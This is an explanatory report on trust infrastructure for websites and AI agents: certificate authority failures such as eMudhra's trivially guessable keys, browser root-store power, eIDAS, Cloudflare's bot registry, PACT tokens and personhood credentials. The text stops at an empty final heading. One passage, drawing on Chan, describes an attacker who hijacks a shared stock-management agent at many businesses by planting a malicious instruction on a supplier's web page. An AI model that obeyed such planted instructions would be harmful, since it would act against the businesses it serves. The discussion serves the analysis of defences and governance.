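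Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that Chrome's staff blocked the certificates, had the issuers revoke them, and searched the transparency logs for other victims. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the logs showed a total of 32 unauthorised certificates. Fadda adds that Google would not guarantee that it had found every victim. A small firm in Accra that did not watch the logs had to depend on Google's search.

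### October 2026: eMudhra

eMudhra, a listed company in Bengaluru, was among the few Indian authorities that the major browsers trusted. One of its intermediate authorities had the number 4 as its private key, and seven more had keys such as 56 and 115.

Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains why this was fatal. In this type of cryptography, the private key is a number d, and the public key is d × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve and "×" means adding G to itself d times using the curve's own addition rule. Finding d from the public key is impractical when d is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10^115 possibilities. But all eight of eMudhra's private keys were below 256, so anyone could compute 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate. Helme recovered all eight on a laptop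 in under a second.

The holder of any of the six keys meant for website certificates could impersonate any website. The holder of either of the other two keys could make malicious software look as if a known publisher had signed it.

eMudhra made the keys in April 2025, at a formal key ceremony where staff follow a script in front of witnesses. An employee later described a flaw in that day's script, according to Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*. The fault lasted 18 months and survived two independent audits (Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). The keys were valid in form, so they passed every structural check, and nobody tried guessing them. Auditors mostly examine whether a company followed its procedure, and here the procedure contained the error.

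An early warning may have come in June 2025, when Sectigo reported that eMudhra had wrongly signed the revocation lists for six of its intermediates, according to Mozilla's public record of such problems (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). eMudhra filed a report and Mozilla closed the case. The 2026 entry, *eMudhra* (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2026), links back to that case. The link does not prove a common cause, but rechecking those keys in 2025 would have taken seconds.

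An outside researcher, who signs as Wayne, finally noticed. He sent the browser makers a message signed with each of the eight keys, proving that he had them. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says the report arrived at 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October, and Chrome blocked the intermediates that evening. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla heard at 20:06 and had finished blocking them in Firefox by 22:59. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on the 20th. Chrome and Firefox users did not have to install an update, because both browsers regularly fetch a short list of blocked certificates.

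Certificate Transparency also protected browsers that require certificates to be logged. The logs held no certificates from these intermediates, so nobody could have used a forgery against those browsers. This is no evidence about other software, however. Most programs that connect to websites without a browser, including those written in Python, Node and Go, check neither the logs nor revocation unless someone sets them up to do so. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice on the incident, says nobody knows whether attackers exploited the keys against such programs. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reported no evidence of misuse, but that is very weak evidence that these programs were not attacked.

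Removing eMudhra from these programs is harder because Sectigo vouched for the same eight keys in May 2025. A program that dropped eMudhra's root but kept Sectigo's would still accept a forgery unless its makers also blocked the eight intermediates one by one. The 39% calculation assumed independence, but eMudhra's error also weakened Sectigo's root, which is far harder to remove because many more sites depend on it.

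eMudhra left the global website-certificate business five days after Wayne's report (eMudhra (2026)). Its chairman said that this work brought in only 1% of revenue and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny, as Greig reports. India's technology ministry opened an investigation but accused some social media accounts of fear-mongering. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* later reported the revocation of eight more authorities and Microsoft's withdrawal of trust. The threat of removal had been a weak deterrent to a company that could give up the whole business for 1% of its sales.

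The larger share of the cleanup falls to others. *eMudhra's certificate blunder leaves enterprises with a lot of cleanup* (Branscombe, 2026) describes businesses that must check and update everything that relies on certificates. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that many products carry their own copies of a root store and that most organisations have no inventory of them. The weak intermediates were due to expire in April 2040, so an old device that never receives an update could accept forged certificates until then.

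Revoking certificates can do damage even when no attacker is involved. Later in October GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates over an error in its documentation, and browsers began showing warnings on government websites (Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*). Industry rules require an authority to revoke certificates that depart from its own published practices, usually within five days, even if the certificates are harmless. Such strict enforcement reduces security failures but causes some exclusion.

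### Why certificates now expire sooner

Revocation depends on software checking whether a certificate has been revoked. Much software never checks, and some of the rest accepts the certificate if it gets no response, because otherwise a broken revocation server would take down every site that relied on it. Expiry doesn't require contacting a server, because every program that reads the certificate can compare the expiry date with its clock.

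So the maximum lifetime has been falling, from five years in 2012 to 398 days by 2020. In April 2025 members of the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, approved a proposal from Apple to cut it further. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A thief who copies the kettle shop's key on the day the shop installs its certificate can now use it for at most 200 days on software that ignores revocation, and the 2029 limit will reduce that to 47 days.

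Replacing certificates by hand every few weeks is impractical, so shorter lifetimes push site owners to automate. Automation is a burden for small organisations with old equipment, but it also makes it easier to leave a failing authority, because a site with automatic renewal can often switch by changing a setting. The limits on lifetime apply only to a website's own certificate, so they would not have helped with eMudhra's intermediates, whose keys anyone could use to sign new certificates.

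### Four companies hold the power of removal

Authorities write many of the rules together with the browser makers, but only Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, which run the big root stores, can enforce them, and each decides alone. Mozilla's root store policy overrides any other requirement that conflicts with it. From September 2027, Google will allow each authority only two active website roots in Chrome, which has forced even DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, to reorganise its certificates. Websites need to avoid showing warnings to Chrome's users, so an authority that Chrome stops trusting has practically lost the market, whatever the other root stores decide.

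This arrangement looks vulnerable to capture. Google makes the most widely used browser, owns a certificate authority that competes with those it judges, and runs some of the logs. An authority facing removal can argue its case on a public mailing list, but the company that proposed the removal makes the final decision.

Browser makers have a better record than that structure suggests. They published their reasons in each case above, and Apple and Mozilla also acted against Entrust. Removing an authority carelessly hurts them too, because users blame the browser when sites break. They have also been the only parties able to act within hours. Still, agreement among the four is less reassuring than it seems, because the smaller ones gain little by trusting an authority that Chrome rejects. People in other countries also can't vote any of the four out.

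### Kazakhstan's certificate

In 2015 Kazakhstan's government asked Mozilla to add its root certificate to Firefox. Mozilla refused once it became clear that the government meant to use the certificate to intercept traffic. The government then tried to reach users directly, and in July 2019 mobile and internet providers in the capital told customers to install a "national security certificate" on their devices or risk losing access to websites.

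Anyone who installed the government's root certificate gave the state the powers of a certificate authority on that device. The provider could send a connection for Facebook to an interception machine, which presented a false Facebook certificate that the browser accepted. The machine decrypted the traffic, could read or change it, and re-encrypted it before passing it to the real Facebook. Researchers at the University of Michigan found 37 intercepted domains, most of them social media and communication services. Certificate Transparency did not help, because browsers exempt roots that users install. Companies and schools use such roots to inspect traffic on their own networks.

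The interception stopped after about three weeks, and the president called it a test. Google, Mozilla and Apple still blocked the certificate in August 2019, even where users had set their devices to trust it. When the government tried again in December 2020, the three companies and Microsoft blocked the new certificate. In this case the browser makers protected people from their own government, but they could use the same power against a government with a better case.

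### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

The European Union has put legal limits on that power. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification, created "qualified" website certificates. These state the legal identity of the website's owner, and their issuers must pass audits and answer to a national supervisory body. Browsers mostly ignored these certificates. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a revision whose Article 45 would oblige browsers to recognise them.

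Supporters, including the Commission and European issuers, argued that shoppers should be able to see which company is behind a website, and that browsers had made this harder in 2019 when they stopped displaying company names prominently. They also objected in principle to a system in which a handful of mostly American companies could exclude an issuer approved and audited under European law, and the issuer had nowhere to appeal.

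The opponents included Mozilla and several hundred security researchers, who signed an open letter in November 2023. They did not object to showing a company's name, but they feared that browsers would also have to accept state-approved authorities for encryption and could not impose security requirements beyond the official ones. An authority approved in one member state could then vouch for any website to users in all 27. If it failed, or if a government pressured it, browser makers might have to keep trusting it. The draft would have created the same technical weakness as Kazakhstan's scheme, to which some opponents compared it, but the comparison went too far because European issuers work under courts and data protection law.

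The final text, Regulation 2024/1183, has been in force since May 2024. It requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way, and it prohibits mandatory requirements for these certificates beyond its own. A recital in the preamble states that browser makers remain free to secure domains and encrypt traffic as they see fit. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding as articles are. If courts follow this one, a browser may show the owner's name from a qualified certificate while relying on its own root store for encryption.

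Under a new Article 45a, a browser maker may take precautionary measures against an identified certificate or set of certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. It must notify the Commission, the supervisory body, the issuer and the certificate's holder. The supervisory body investigates, and if it leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

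Blocking eMudhra's eight intermediates would have fitted this procedure easily, because the keys were provably broken and the browser makers could have acted first and written their letters afterwards. Removing Entrust would not have fitted easily, because Google's case rested on years of poor conduct, with no breach of any identified certificate. For qualified certificates, Article 45a gives issuers the outside review they lack elsewhere, but it weakens browsers' power to remove an issuer for a bad record, which is the kind of removal most likely to come before a disaster. How much it weakens that power depends on whether browsers can keep identity and encryption separate in practice.

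### What agent systems have copied

The Agent Name Service has copied the most from website certificates, including the domain test, the trusted root and the transparency log. DNSid has a log too. Web Bot Auth has borrowed only short lifetimes, which it applies to signatures, and has no revocation step.

The agent designs copy safeguards from website certificates but leave out much of what made them effective. Browsers reject unlogged certificates and require timestamps from separate log operators, whereas the Agent Name Service lets the authority that registers agents also run the log. None of the three agent designs has an equivalent of the block lists that stopped eMudhra's intermediate certificates in Chrome and Firefox within hours. An outsider found eMudhra's weak keys by reading public certificates, which could not happen with a DNSid log that its owner keeps private.

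All three designs also depend on website certificates and the DNS. A shop that verifies agents under Web Bot Auth downloads each provider's keys over an ordinary secure connection, usually with non-browser software that checks neither certificate logs nor revocation. An attacker with a forged certificate and control of the network could substitute its own keys, and the shop would then accept the attacker's signatures. The hijackers of .gh could have done the same for any agent named under that domain, or registered a false agent with the Agent Name Service, whose log would at least have kept a public record. Buyers of verification software should ask whether it requires Certificate Transparency timestamps and how soon it receives root store changes.

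Browser makers could remove DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust because websites had other authorities to go to. Even then, the Dutch state needed an extra week to switch, and Symantec's customers took more than a year. The Agent Name Service begins with a single registration authority. Until a second one is running and clients accept it, nobody can remove the first without cutting off every agent it has registered.

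## Private firms that decide which agents get in

Browser makers decide which certificate authorities survive, and the companies that handle websites' traffic and payments are gaining similar power over AI agents. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues that governments should mostly leave agent infrastructure to private firms. Chan uses "agent infrastructure" to mean the shared protocols and systems that agents need to work usefully and safely. These include the eight verification jobs and much more, such as spending limits.

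### Chan's argument

Chan begins with firms' incentives. People prefer agents they can control, so agent providers have a reason to build permissions that users can limit and withdraw, previews of what an agent is about to do, and ways to undo its actions. Websites have a reason to check agents before admitting them, since letting in every agent may overwhelm a site with spam and blocking them all loses orders. Companies that already sell protection against bots will want to supply those checks.

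The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on many firms at once. In Chan's example, several businesses use the same agent to manage their stock, and an attacker hijacks the agent at all of them by planting one malicious instruction on a supplier's web page. Few customers choose an agent based on how much it adds to this kind of risk. Chan therefore sees a stronger case for a government role here, and points out that the United States created its council for monitoring system-wide financial risk only after the 2008 crisis.

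Chan thinks only one task clearly requires a government. If a business wants its agent to show a supplier an official ID, the state has to give the supplier a way to check it, such as a public key. For other tasks, Chan recommends that governments monitor security, neutrality (whether a system works well for every agent) and interoperability (whether it works with rival systems). If they found failures, they could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate the companies, or set up trusted institutions. Chan would not start with these measures, because governments may lack the skill to build such systems and users may fear surveillance.

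The prediction that private firms would build verification systems has held up well. Companies have proposed Web Bot Auth, the Agent Name Service and the card networks' schemes for shopping agents. The premise about official ID is harder to test, because Web Bot Auth and DNSid check only a web address or a domain name and require no official document.

Reputation seems to work much better at keeping firms careful when somebody else can remove a careless one. Chan expects reputation to keep many companies careful, and names Symantec among the organisations that specialise in security. Despite its reputation, Symantec signed certificates that nobody had requested, and the trouble ended only when browser makers stopped trusting it.

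Chan also mostly asks who will build these systems, which is an easier question than who should run them. Once a protocol exists, somebody has to keep the lists, choose the default settings and remove offenders. This work leaves room for favouritism even when the protocol is open to all. Cloudflare is the best company to examine for favouritism because it does more of this work than any other company described here.

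### Cloudflare's lists, labels and prices

Cloudflare has published a list of verified bots since 2022, according to Lee's *The age of agents*, and its default settings have historically let those bots through. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a listed bot to identify itself honestly, either by signing its requests with Web Bot Auth or by one of two older methods based on network addresses. The bot must also keep its request rate reasonable and obey robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists pages that programs should not visit.

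Cloudflare removes a service from the list if, for example, the service leaves security holes unpatched, an attacker takes over its addresses, or its traffic does not match its stated purpose. The company also reserves the right to move a bot to another category. These rules are reasonable, though several leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them.

In August 2025 Cloudflare added a second category, signed agents, for agents that many different users direct. The software running such an agent must sign its requests and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first four members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, and two firms, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, that rent out browsers for agents to control remotely.

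Cloudflare sells a rival to those last two, called Browser Rendering, so its classification is a fair test of Cloudflare's neutrality. Lee reports that Cloudflare put Browser Rendering in the signed-agent category alongside its competitors. Cloudflare also always gives the product a bot score of 1, which marks a request as almost certainly automated. It did not list Browser Rendering as a verified bot, because customers direct its traffic. It did verify another of its products, URL Scanner, because Cloudflare directs that traffic itself and signs it separately. Both decisions follow the published rule, and neither favours Cloudflare's own browser over its rivals, but the only evidence for this comes from Cloudflare.

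Cloudflare now counts user-directed agents as verified bots too, and labels each entry "direct" if one company sends all the traffic or "intermediary" if many end users do. Browser Rendering, which could not be a verified bot in 2025 because anyone could control it, seems to qualify under the new wording, as do Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The new labels are probably clearer for a shop, but Cloudflare rewrote the definition while competing in the market it governs.

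On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare launched BotBase, a searchable directory of every bot it tracks, first for buyers of its enterprise bot product. Cloudflare's *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026) describes how the directory sorts bots by behaviour, with separate entries for search, agents, training and several other activities. According to Laxman in *BotBase for Operators* ("operators" is Cloudflare's term for companies that run bots), submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023. Staff used to judge each one by hand. Since late August, software has checked whether a bot duplicates an existing entry, whether its name overlaps with another's, and whether its signature or address list works. Staff now review only the doubtful cases.

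Payment systems developed alongside the lists. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default and was previewing a way for sites to charge them, with Cloudflare handling the money. On 4 August 2026 it announced wallets and optional identities for agents, extending paid access from crawlers to any program that requests any resource (Manic, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, 2026). The commercial reasoning, according to Fortune (2026), is that people dislike making hundreds of tiny payments and bots do not, so a site could sell single articles or pieces of data for pennies. By 30 September, Cloudflare was presenting all this as one package for seeing who visits a site, deciding who gets in and charging them (*The Internet has a second audience*, 2026).

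The newest part is the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which Cloudflare announced on 5 November in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). It addresses the problem that a website sees a hosted agent but not the customer behind it. According to Rijo's summary in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), Cloudflare wants standards bodies to adopt the principle that a site's relationship with its user, and each side's security duties, should stay in place when an agent acts between them. Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members, so outsiders cannot yet tell whose interests it represents.

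One of the accompanying controls is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account behind a shared agent. If Ana and a fraudster use the same agent provider, the kettle shop can block the fraudster's code and still serve Ana. Buyers should ask whether every shop receives the same code for Ana, since that would threaten her privacy by letting shops combine their records of her. A code computed separately for each shop would prevent that.

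### How many jobs one company holds

| Job | What Cloudflare does | Who else can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Proposed Web Bot Auth, supplies one of its two authors and is forming the delegation coalition | The IETF working group, which has the final decision on Web Bot Auth |
| Checking identity | Vets each submitted bot | Any site can check a signature, but few can vet a provider |
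| Issuing | Offers agents an optional identity | Agent providers, which sign for themselves |
| Keeping the registry | Runs BotBase and a public list on Radar | Anyone who publishes a list |
| Checking at the door | Applies the rules for sites on its network | Rival proxies, or the site itself |
| Auditing | Publishes traffic patterns for the bots it lists | Outsiders, but only for what Cloudflare publishes |
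| Removing offenders | Strikes bots off its allowlist | Each site, for itself |
| Hearing appeals | Reviews resubmitted applications | Nobody |

Cloudflare also collects payment and sells tools for building agents, so its customers include both the websites that agents visit and the developers who build agents. It got this position by already carrying the websites' traffic when agents arrived and then adding conveniences that its customers had some reason to want, not through any law or standard.

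### The gatekeeper complaint and Cloudflare's reply

Hogg and Hwang argued against this arrangement early, in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (2025). Cloudflare alone maintains the block list, so it decides which crawlers count as offenders. It has its own AI products and partners, and Hogg and Hwang ask what would happen to a new crawler that competed with one of those partners. They also stress that defaults are powerful because most site owners never change them.

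They give Cloudflare over 82% of the global market for protection against bots and floods of traffic, then restate this as 82% of the web. The second figure cannot be right, because they also put Cloudflare in front of only about 20% of websites. That share still matters, because an agent provider can ignore a refusal from one shop but not one that covers a fifth of websites.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts the signatures but objects to Cloudflare's approval programme built around them. Cloudflare required providers to apply, comply with its policy and send enough traffic, and it delisted inactive bots. A traffic minimum is hard on newcomers, who may need the listing to get the traffic. Nemethi later proposed a competing way to find agents, so this is a rival's complaint, but it is specific and easy to check. Cloudflare's current rules set two conditions, neither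 of which is a traffic minimum. Nemethi asks for a neutral directory that no single checker controls. The IETF group's *DRAFT Charter* reflected a similar worry and would have barred any new "choke points" around the identity of programs that are not browsers.

Cloudflare replies that anyone can write a registry and each site chooses which to trust. It backs this with demonstration code that works on an ordinary web server outside its network. It also publishes its own list of trusted bots in the same format, so a shop can use Cloudflare's judgement without buying its services. Laxman adds that the site owner always makes the final decision on what to admit.

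The reply is sound for a site that dislikes Cloudflare's list, but much less so for an agent provider that Cloudflare refuses. The provider must persuade sites one at a time to override a setting that most have never looked at. In September, Cloudflare began blocking agents by default on pages with advertisements, which shows how widely a default can apply.

Site owners could also regain some control by stating their own rules. Hogg and Hwang want a stronger robots.txt, with separate permissions for AI search and AI training. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json that sets out how agents may behave on a site. Honest agents would follow it, and the site could block only those that don't. The proposal suits shops and booking services better than sites that depend on advertising. However, a file cannot stop an agent that ignores it, and Hogg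 and Hwang concede that many AI crawlers already ignore robots.txt, so sites would still need someone to screen agents.

Nothing in this record shows Cloudflare favouring its own agents, though it has the means and a motive to do so. Chan's remedy is monitoring, which would be hard for outsiders because the public can see the bots on the list but not the applications that Cloudflare turned down.

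### PACT: vouching for visitors without naming them

Web Bot Auth is for agents that want sites to recognise them. It doesn't help Ana if a shop mistakes her for a bot when she visits it herself through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides her network address. On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the shopping platform Shopify.

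Mozilla (2026) explains the idea behind it. A site can prevent floods without knowing who its visitors are, as long as no visitor can come back too often. Such a limit only works if it attaches to something that an attacker cannot cheaply multiply, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. For Ana it would work like this:

1. Her VPN company acts as an Anchor, the scheme's name for a body that vouches for its users. It gives her browser a few single-use tokens, called Endorsements.
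2. When she visits the kettle shop, her browser hands one Endorsement to a Moderator, which sets the limits for that shop. The Moderator may be the shop itself or a company it hires.
3. The cryptography proves that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors the Moderator trusts, without revealing which. The Moderator gives Ana's browser a Credential in return.
4. The Credential contains a hidden counter. On later visits the Moderator learns only whether the counter passes a threshold, and it can raise or lower the counter without seeing the value.
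5. If the browser starts flooding the shop, the Moderator lowers the counter or declines to renew the Credential.

Cloudflare promised in its announcement proof that "a human is in the loop". Mozilla's design proves only that some trusted body once vouched for the visitor and that the visitor is still within the limit. A spammer with a paid VPN account passes until they reach the limit. Ana's agent also passes if it carries her Credential. The shop cannot tell from the Credential whether she or the agent is visiting, so she bears the consequences if the agent misbehaves. An agent provider could instead run its own Anchor, which each Moderator could accept or refuse. Someone with five subscriptions could hold five Endorsements, whereas a personhood scheme such as World ID is meant to give each person only one credential.

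Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, calculate the remaining exposure. An abuser who holds E Endorsements and can make X requests before the Moderator cuts off a Credential gets X × E requests in all. With 4 Endorsements and 50 requests, that is 200. Somebody who buys 1,000 such accounts gets 200,000 requests, so the cost of an attack depends on the price of an account.

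### Would PACT create an oligopoly of trust?

The security blog rud.is accepts most of the cryptography but criticizes the lack of governance. Somebody has to decide who is trusted to vouch for others, and most of PACT's backers would gain from keeping that group small. Google earns money from logged-in users, Microsoft already sells identity services, and Cloudflare both protects websites and hosts agents. People refused a token would have nobody to complain to.

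The blog also describes a ratchet, in which blocking visitors without tokens becomes more attractive as more people get tokens. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits a day, 600 from people and 400 from bots, and only people carry tokens. When 10% of the people have tokens, 57% of the visitors without one are people, and the shop would lose most of its customers by blocking them all. When 95% of people have tokens, only 7% of the visitors without one are people, and blocking them looks sensible. The remaining 30 people, who might use Tor or unusual browsers, can then no longer get in, even though nobody has made tokens compulsory. The shop would also shut out archive crawlers, news-feed readers and the scanners that researchers use to map the internet. The blogger does such scanning and so has a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

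Criminals might also farm tokens and sell them. The obvious defence is to issue tokens only to approved hardware, which would bring back Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let devices certify their browser and operating system to websites. Google abandoned it in 2023 after heavy criticism. The blog goes too far in calling PACT the same power structure under a new name, because the earlier plan put device makers in charge, while under PACT any site with accounts could be an Anchor.

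The makers base their answer on that openness. Each site picks its Moderator and each Moderator picks its Anchors, so a new Moderator or Anchor can join without a dominant company's consent. Sites would fall back on existing methods, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots), for visitors without Endorsements. Mozilla adds that PACT gives sites no new power to lock people out, because they can already do so with shared account systems.

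Parts of the design still encourage Moderators to accept only a few Anchors. By the X × E formula, a Moderator that accepts ten small Anchors lets an abuser collect Endorsements from all ten, while one giant Anchor may cover the same honest users with fewer Endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues themselves advise Moderators to cover their users while keeping the number of Endorsements low. The Moderator also cannot see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, so everyone starts with the same allowance, which Mozilla expects to match the weakest Anchor on the list. Adding a doubtful Anchor could therefore lower the starting allowance for every honest visitor.

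Hiding an Anchor's identity also makes a bad Anchor hard to find. A thief with an Anchor's key could create unlimited Endorsements, and a Moderator would know only that the abuse came through some Anchor on its list. Mozilla wants browsers to send encrypted reports that reveal each Anchor's overall abuse rate without revealing which Anchor any individual uses. It admits that without this information, sites would be cautious about which Anchors they accept, and a new kind of gatekeeper could emerge. In the July draft by Schlesinger and colleagues, the section on this feedback was a single sentence noting work still to be done.

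The fallback is also weak. Mozilla says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do, so sites have little reason to keep offering them to visitors without tokens. The blog asks for an explicit promise that nobody will suffer for lacking a token, a way to appeal when a token is refused, and an exemption for research and archive traffic. The makers say crawlers could use the scheme with their own Anchors, which partly meets the last request, but they offer neither the promise nor the appeal.

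PACT is still at the design stage. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants discussed it at a workshop in Cloudflare's London office in May and agreed that agents in a browser fall within its scope. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* found no deployment timeline in June, and *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) confirmed at the end of July that sites could not yet use it. PACT's architecture comes from the MoLE draft, an individual submission by authors from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare that expires on 7 January 2027 unless they renew it. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss the draft, but adoption would take several more steps.

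### Card networks can also decide who pays

Mastercard announced Agent Pay, its scheme for shopping agents, in April 2025, and Visa followed with its Trusted Agent Protocol that October. Both use Web Bot Auth to confirm which agent is calling, according to Lohe and Allen in *Securing agentic commerce*. Cloudflare (2025) says that American Express will use it too. PPC Land reports that the schemes are meant to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots, find out whether an agent represents a known customer, and learn what the customer told it to do.

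A signature alone cannot settle the third. If Ana disputes the charge for a camping-stove kettle that her agent bought by mistake, a card network's rules can determine who bears the loss. Card networks already do this for human shoppers. When a shopper confirms an online payment through the bank's check known as 3-D Secure, the loss from fraud usually moves from the shop to the bank.

A card network could extend that method to agents, within the limits of consumer law, by protecting shops that sell to agents on its approved list and leaving them liable when they sell to any others. Few shops would then accept unlisted agents, even though the network would not be blocking them directly, as Cloudflare can. A shop that joins either scheme should find out who pays when an approved agent makes an honest mistake, and an agent provider should ask what it costs to get on the list and who can remove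 it.

Card networks have an established procedure for disputes between shops and cardholders, which is more than the agent registries offer, but it was not designed for agent providers that a network refuses to approve. The European Union has also intervened in card networks. Since 2015 it has capped the fees that banks collect on most consumer card payments at 0.2% of the price for debit cards and 0.3% for credit cards. Chan recommends roughly this order, with firms building first and governments regulating once a problem is clear, but shops paid the higher fees in the meantime.

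### Signs of capture

Self-preference is easiest to spot when a rule changes, by comparing how the change affects the operator's own agents and its rivals' agents. Cloudflare said in October 2025 that agents built with its own software kit would soon be able to shop through the card networks' protocols. If agents built with other kits waited longer for the same access, or were refused more often, that would be evidence of capture. To check, outsiders would need refusal rates and review times for each provider, which a regulator could demand.

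Fees for articles go mostly to the sites that publish them, but fees for recognition go to the operator, which then profits when unrecognised agents struggle to get access. An operator that blocks agents by default and takes a share of paid entry has a weaker form of the same incentive. A block that widens shortly before a paid route opens would suggest that the operator is acting on it.

Until 28 August 2026, Cloudflare normally rejected bots without giving a reason. Companies told Laxman's team that submitting a bot felt like a "black box", and they had to email support to learn whether anyone had looked at it. Cloudflare now shows the status of each submission, gives the reason for a rejection and lists steps to fix it. A stricter test is whether a company could have predicted its rejection from the published rules, because if it could not, the operator is applying rules it has not published.

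An appeal has to go to someone who did not make the original decision, who can overrule it, and who must answer by a deadline. The owner of a rejected bot can correct the form and resubmit it to Cloudflare, which fixes errors in the form but doesn't help if Cloudflare made the mistake. Laxman describes a way for bot owners to ask websites directly for admission, but only as a longer-term goal.

Portability depends on what an agent provider or a shop would have to redo if it left one of these firms. A provider could keep its Web Bot Auth keys, and other networks can copy Cloudflare's approvals from its published list, but the provider would lose its record of good behaviour. PACT would have the same weakness, because a Credential works only with the Moderator that issued it. If a shop changed Moderators, every returning customer would go back to a starting allowance, and customers would lose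 more good standing the larger the old Moderator was.

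## Proving there is a person: biometric IDs and their issuers

PACT limits what a visitor can do with each account, but a shop using it cannot tell whether ten accounts belong to ten people or one. The manufacturer with three hundred review accounts could pay for all of them and keep each one under its limit. To catch the manufacturer, the shop has to count people, which requires an issuer that has already checked that they are different people.

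### One credential per person, from each issuer

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for websites to count people without learning who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder can use it on many websites, and nobody can link those visits, even if the websites and the issuer combine their records. The issuer doesn't need biometrics. A state could, for instance, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

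If Ana enrols with a passport, the scheme could work like this:

1. The issuer checks her passport and records that somebody has used it to enrol.
2. Her phone creates a private and a public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list without recording whose it is.
3. When the kettle shop asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the shop that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds the private key to one of the public keys on the list.
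4. The phone also sends a nullifier, a number that it computes from her credential and the shop's identity. The number is the same each time she signs up at this shop, so the shop would notice a second account. Every other shop gets a different number, and no shop can work back from it to her credential.

This privacy makes lost credentials harder to cancel. If Ana loses her phone, the issuer doesn't know which key is hers. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, which website certificates also rely on where revocation fails. An issuer could also accidentally undo the anonymity, for example by logging when it checked each passport and when it added each key.

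Adler and colleagues relied on AI systems being unable, in 2024, to pass as a person in the physical world or to break strong cryptography. Enrolment therefore has to depend on at least one offline step, such as the office visit that a passport requires. A person who has enrolled can still hand their account to an agent, and the credential only limits how many accounts they can hand over.

She could also use the credential openly, to show that a real person stands behind her agent. If the agent abused the shop, the shop could suspend her credential, and she could not get around the suspension by sending another agent. If a bidder on an auction site used five agents to make low offers so that an item looked cheap, the seller could see that all five belonged to one person. But the credential hides Ana's name, so someone harmed by her agent would not know whom to sue. It also doesn't suit a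 company's purchasing agent, because the company is not a person and would have to borrow an employee's credential.

Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy users to reveal that they back their agents, which would lead websites to suspect agents without a credential. They count this as an advantage, but it is much the same ratchet that rud.is feared from PACT's tokens, and it would hurt honest people whom no issuer has enrolled.

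### What several issuers cost

Adler and colleagues warn that personhood credentials could concentrate power in a few institutions. An issuer might decide which websites may use its credentials, and a large website might decide which issuers to accept. If there were only one issuer, people who distrusted its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential, and anyone it wrongly refused could not apply elsewhere.

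Two of the lead authors, Adler and Hitzig, worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the iris-scanning project World. But their paper does not endorse a particular design, and it warns that issuers with cryptocurrency tokens, such as World, may have complicated financial ties to the people they enrol.

They propose having several issuers, each of which gives a person one credential. But a shop that accepts five issuers may admit one person five times. The shop cannot detect this, because the cryptography that stops websites from tracking Ana also hides that the five credentials are hers. A manufacturer that wants 300 review accounts would have to recruit 300 people if the shop accepted one issuer, but only 60 if it accepted five. Recruiting them might also be cheaper, since a person with five credentials gives up less by selling one. Even so, recruiting 60 people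 is much harder than having one employee create the accounts with a list of email addresses.

In return, a shop that accepts several issuers turns away fewer honest customers. Suppose each issuer covers 60% of the shop's customers, independently of the others. A single issuer would leave out 40% of customers, and five would leave out 0.4^5, or about 1%. These figures are illustrative, and the 1% is probably too low because people who lack one document often lack others.

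A shop can reduce duplicates by choosing issuers whose members barely overlap, such as two states that enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with each other whether somebody has already used it, but a shared check might involve an issuer the person wanted to avoid. How many issuers to accept depends on how much harm a duplicate does. A shop can accept more issuers than the organiser of a close vote, because it can tolerate one customer posting five reviews, whereas one person voting five times could change the result.

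### Checking that a newcomer is new

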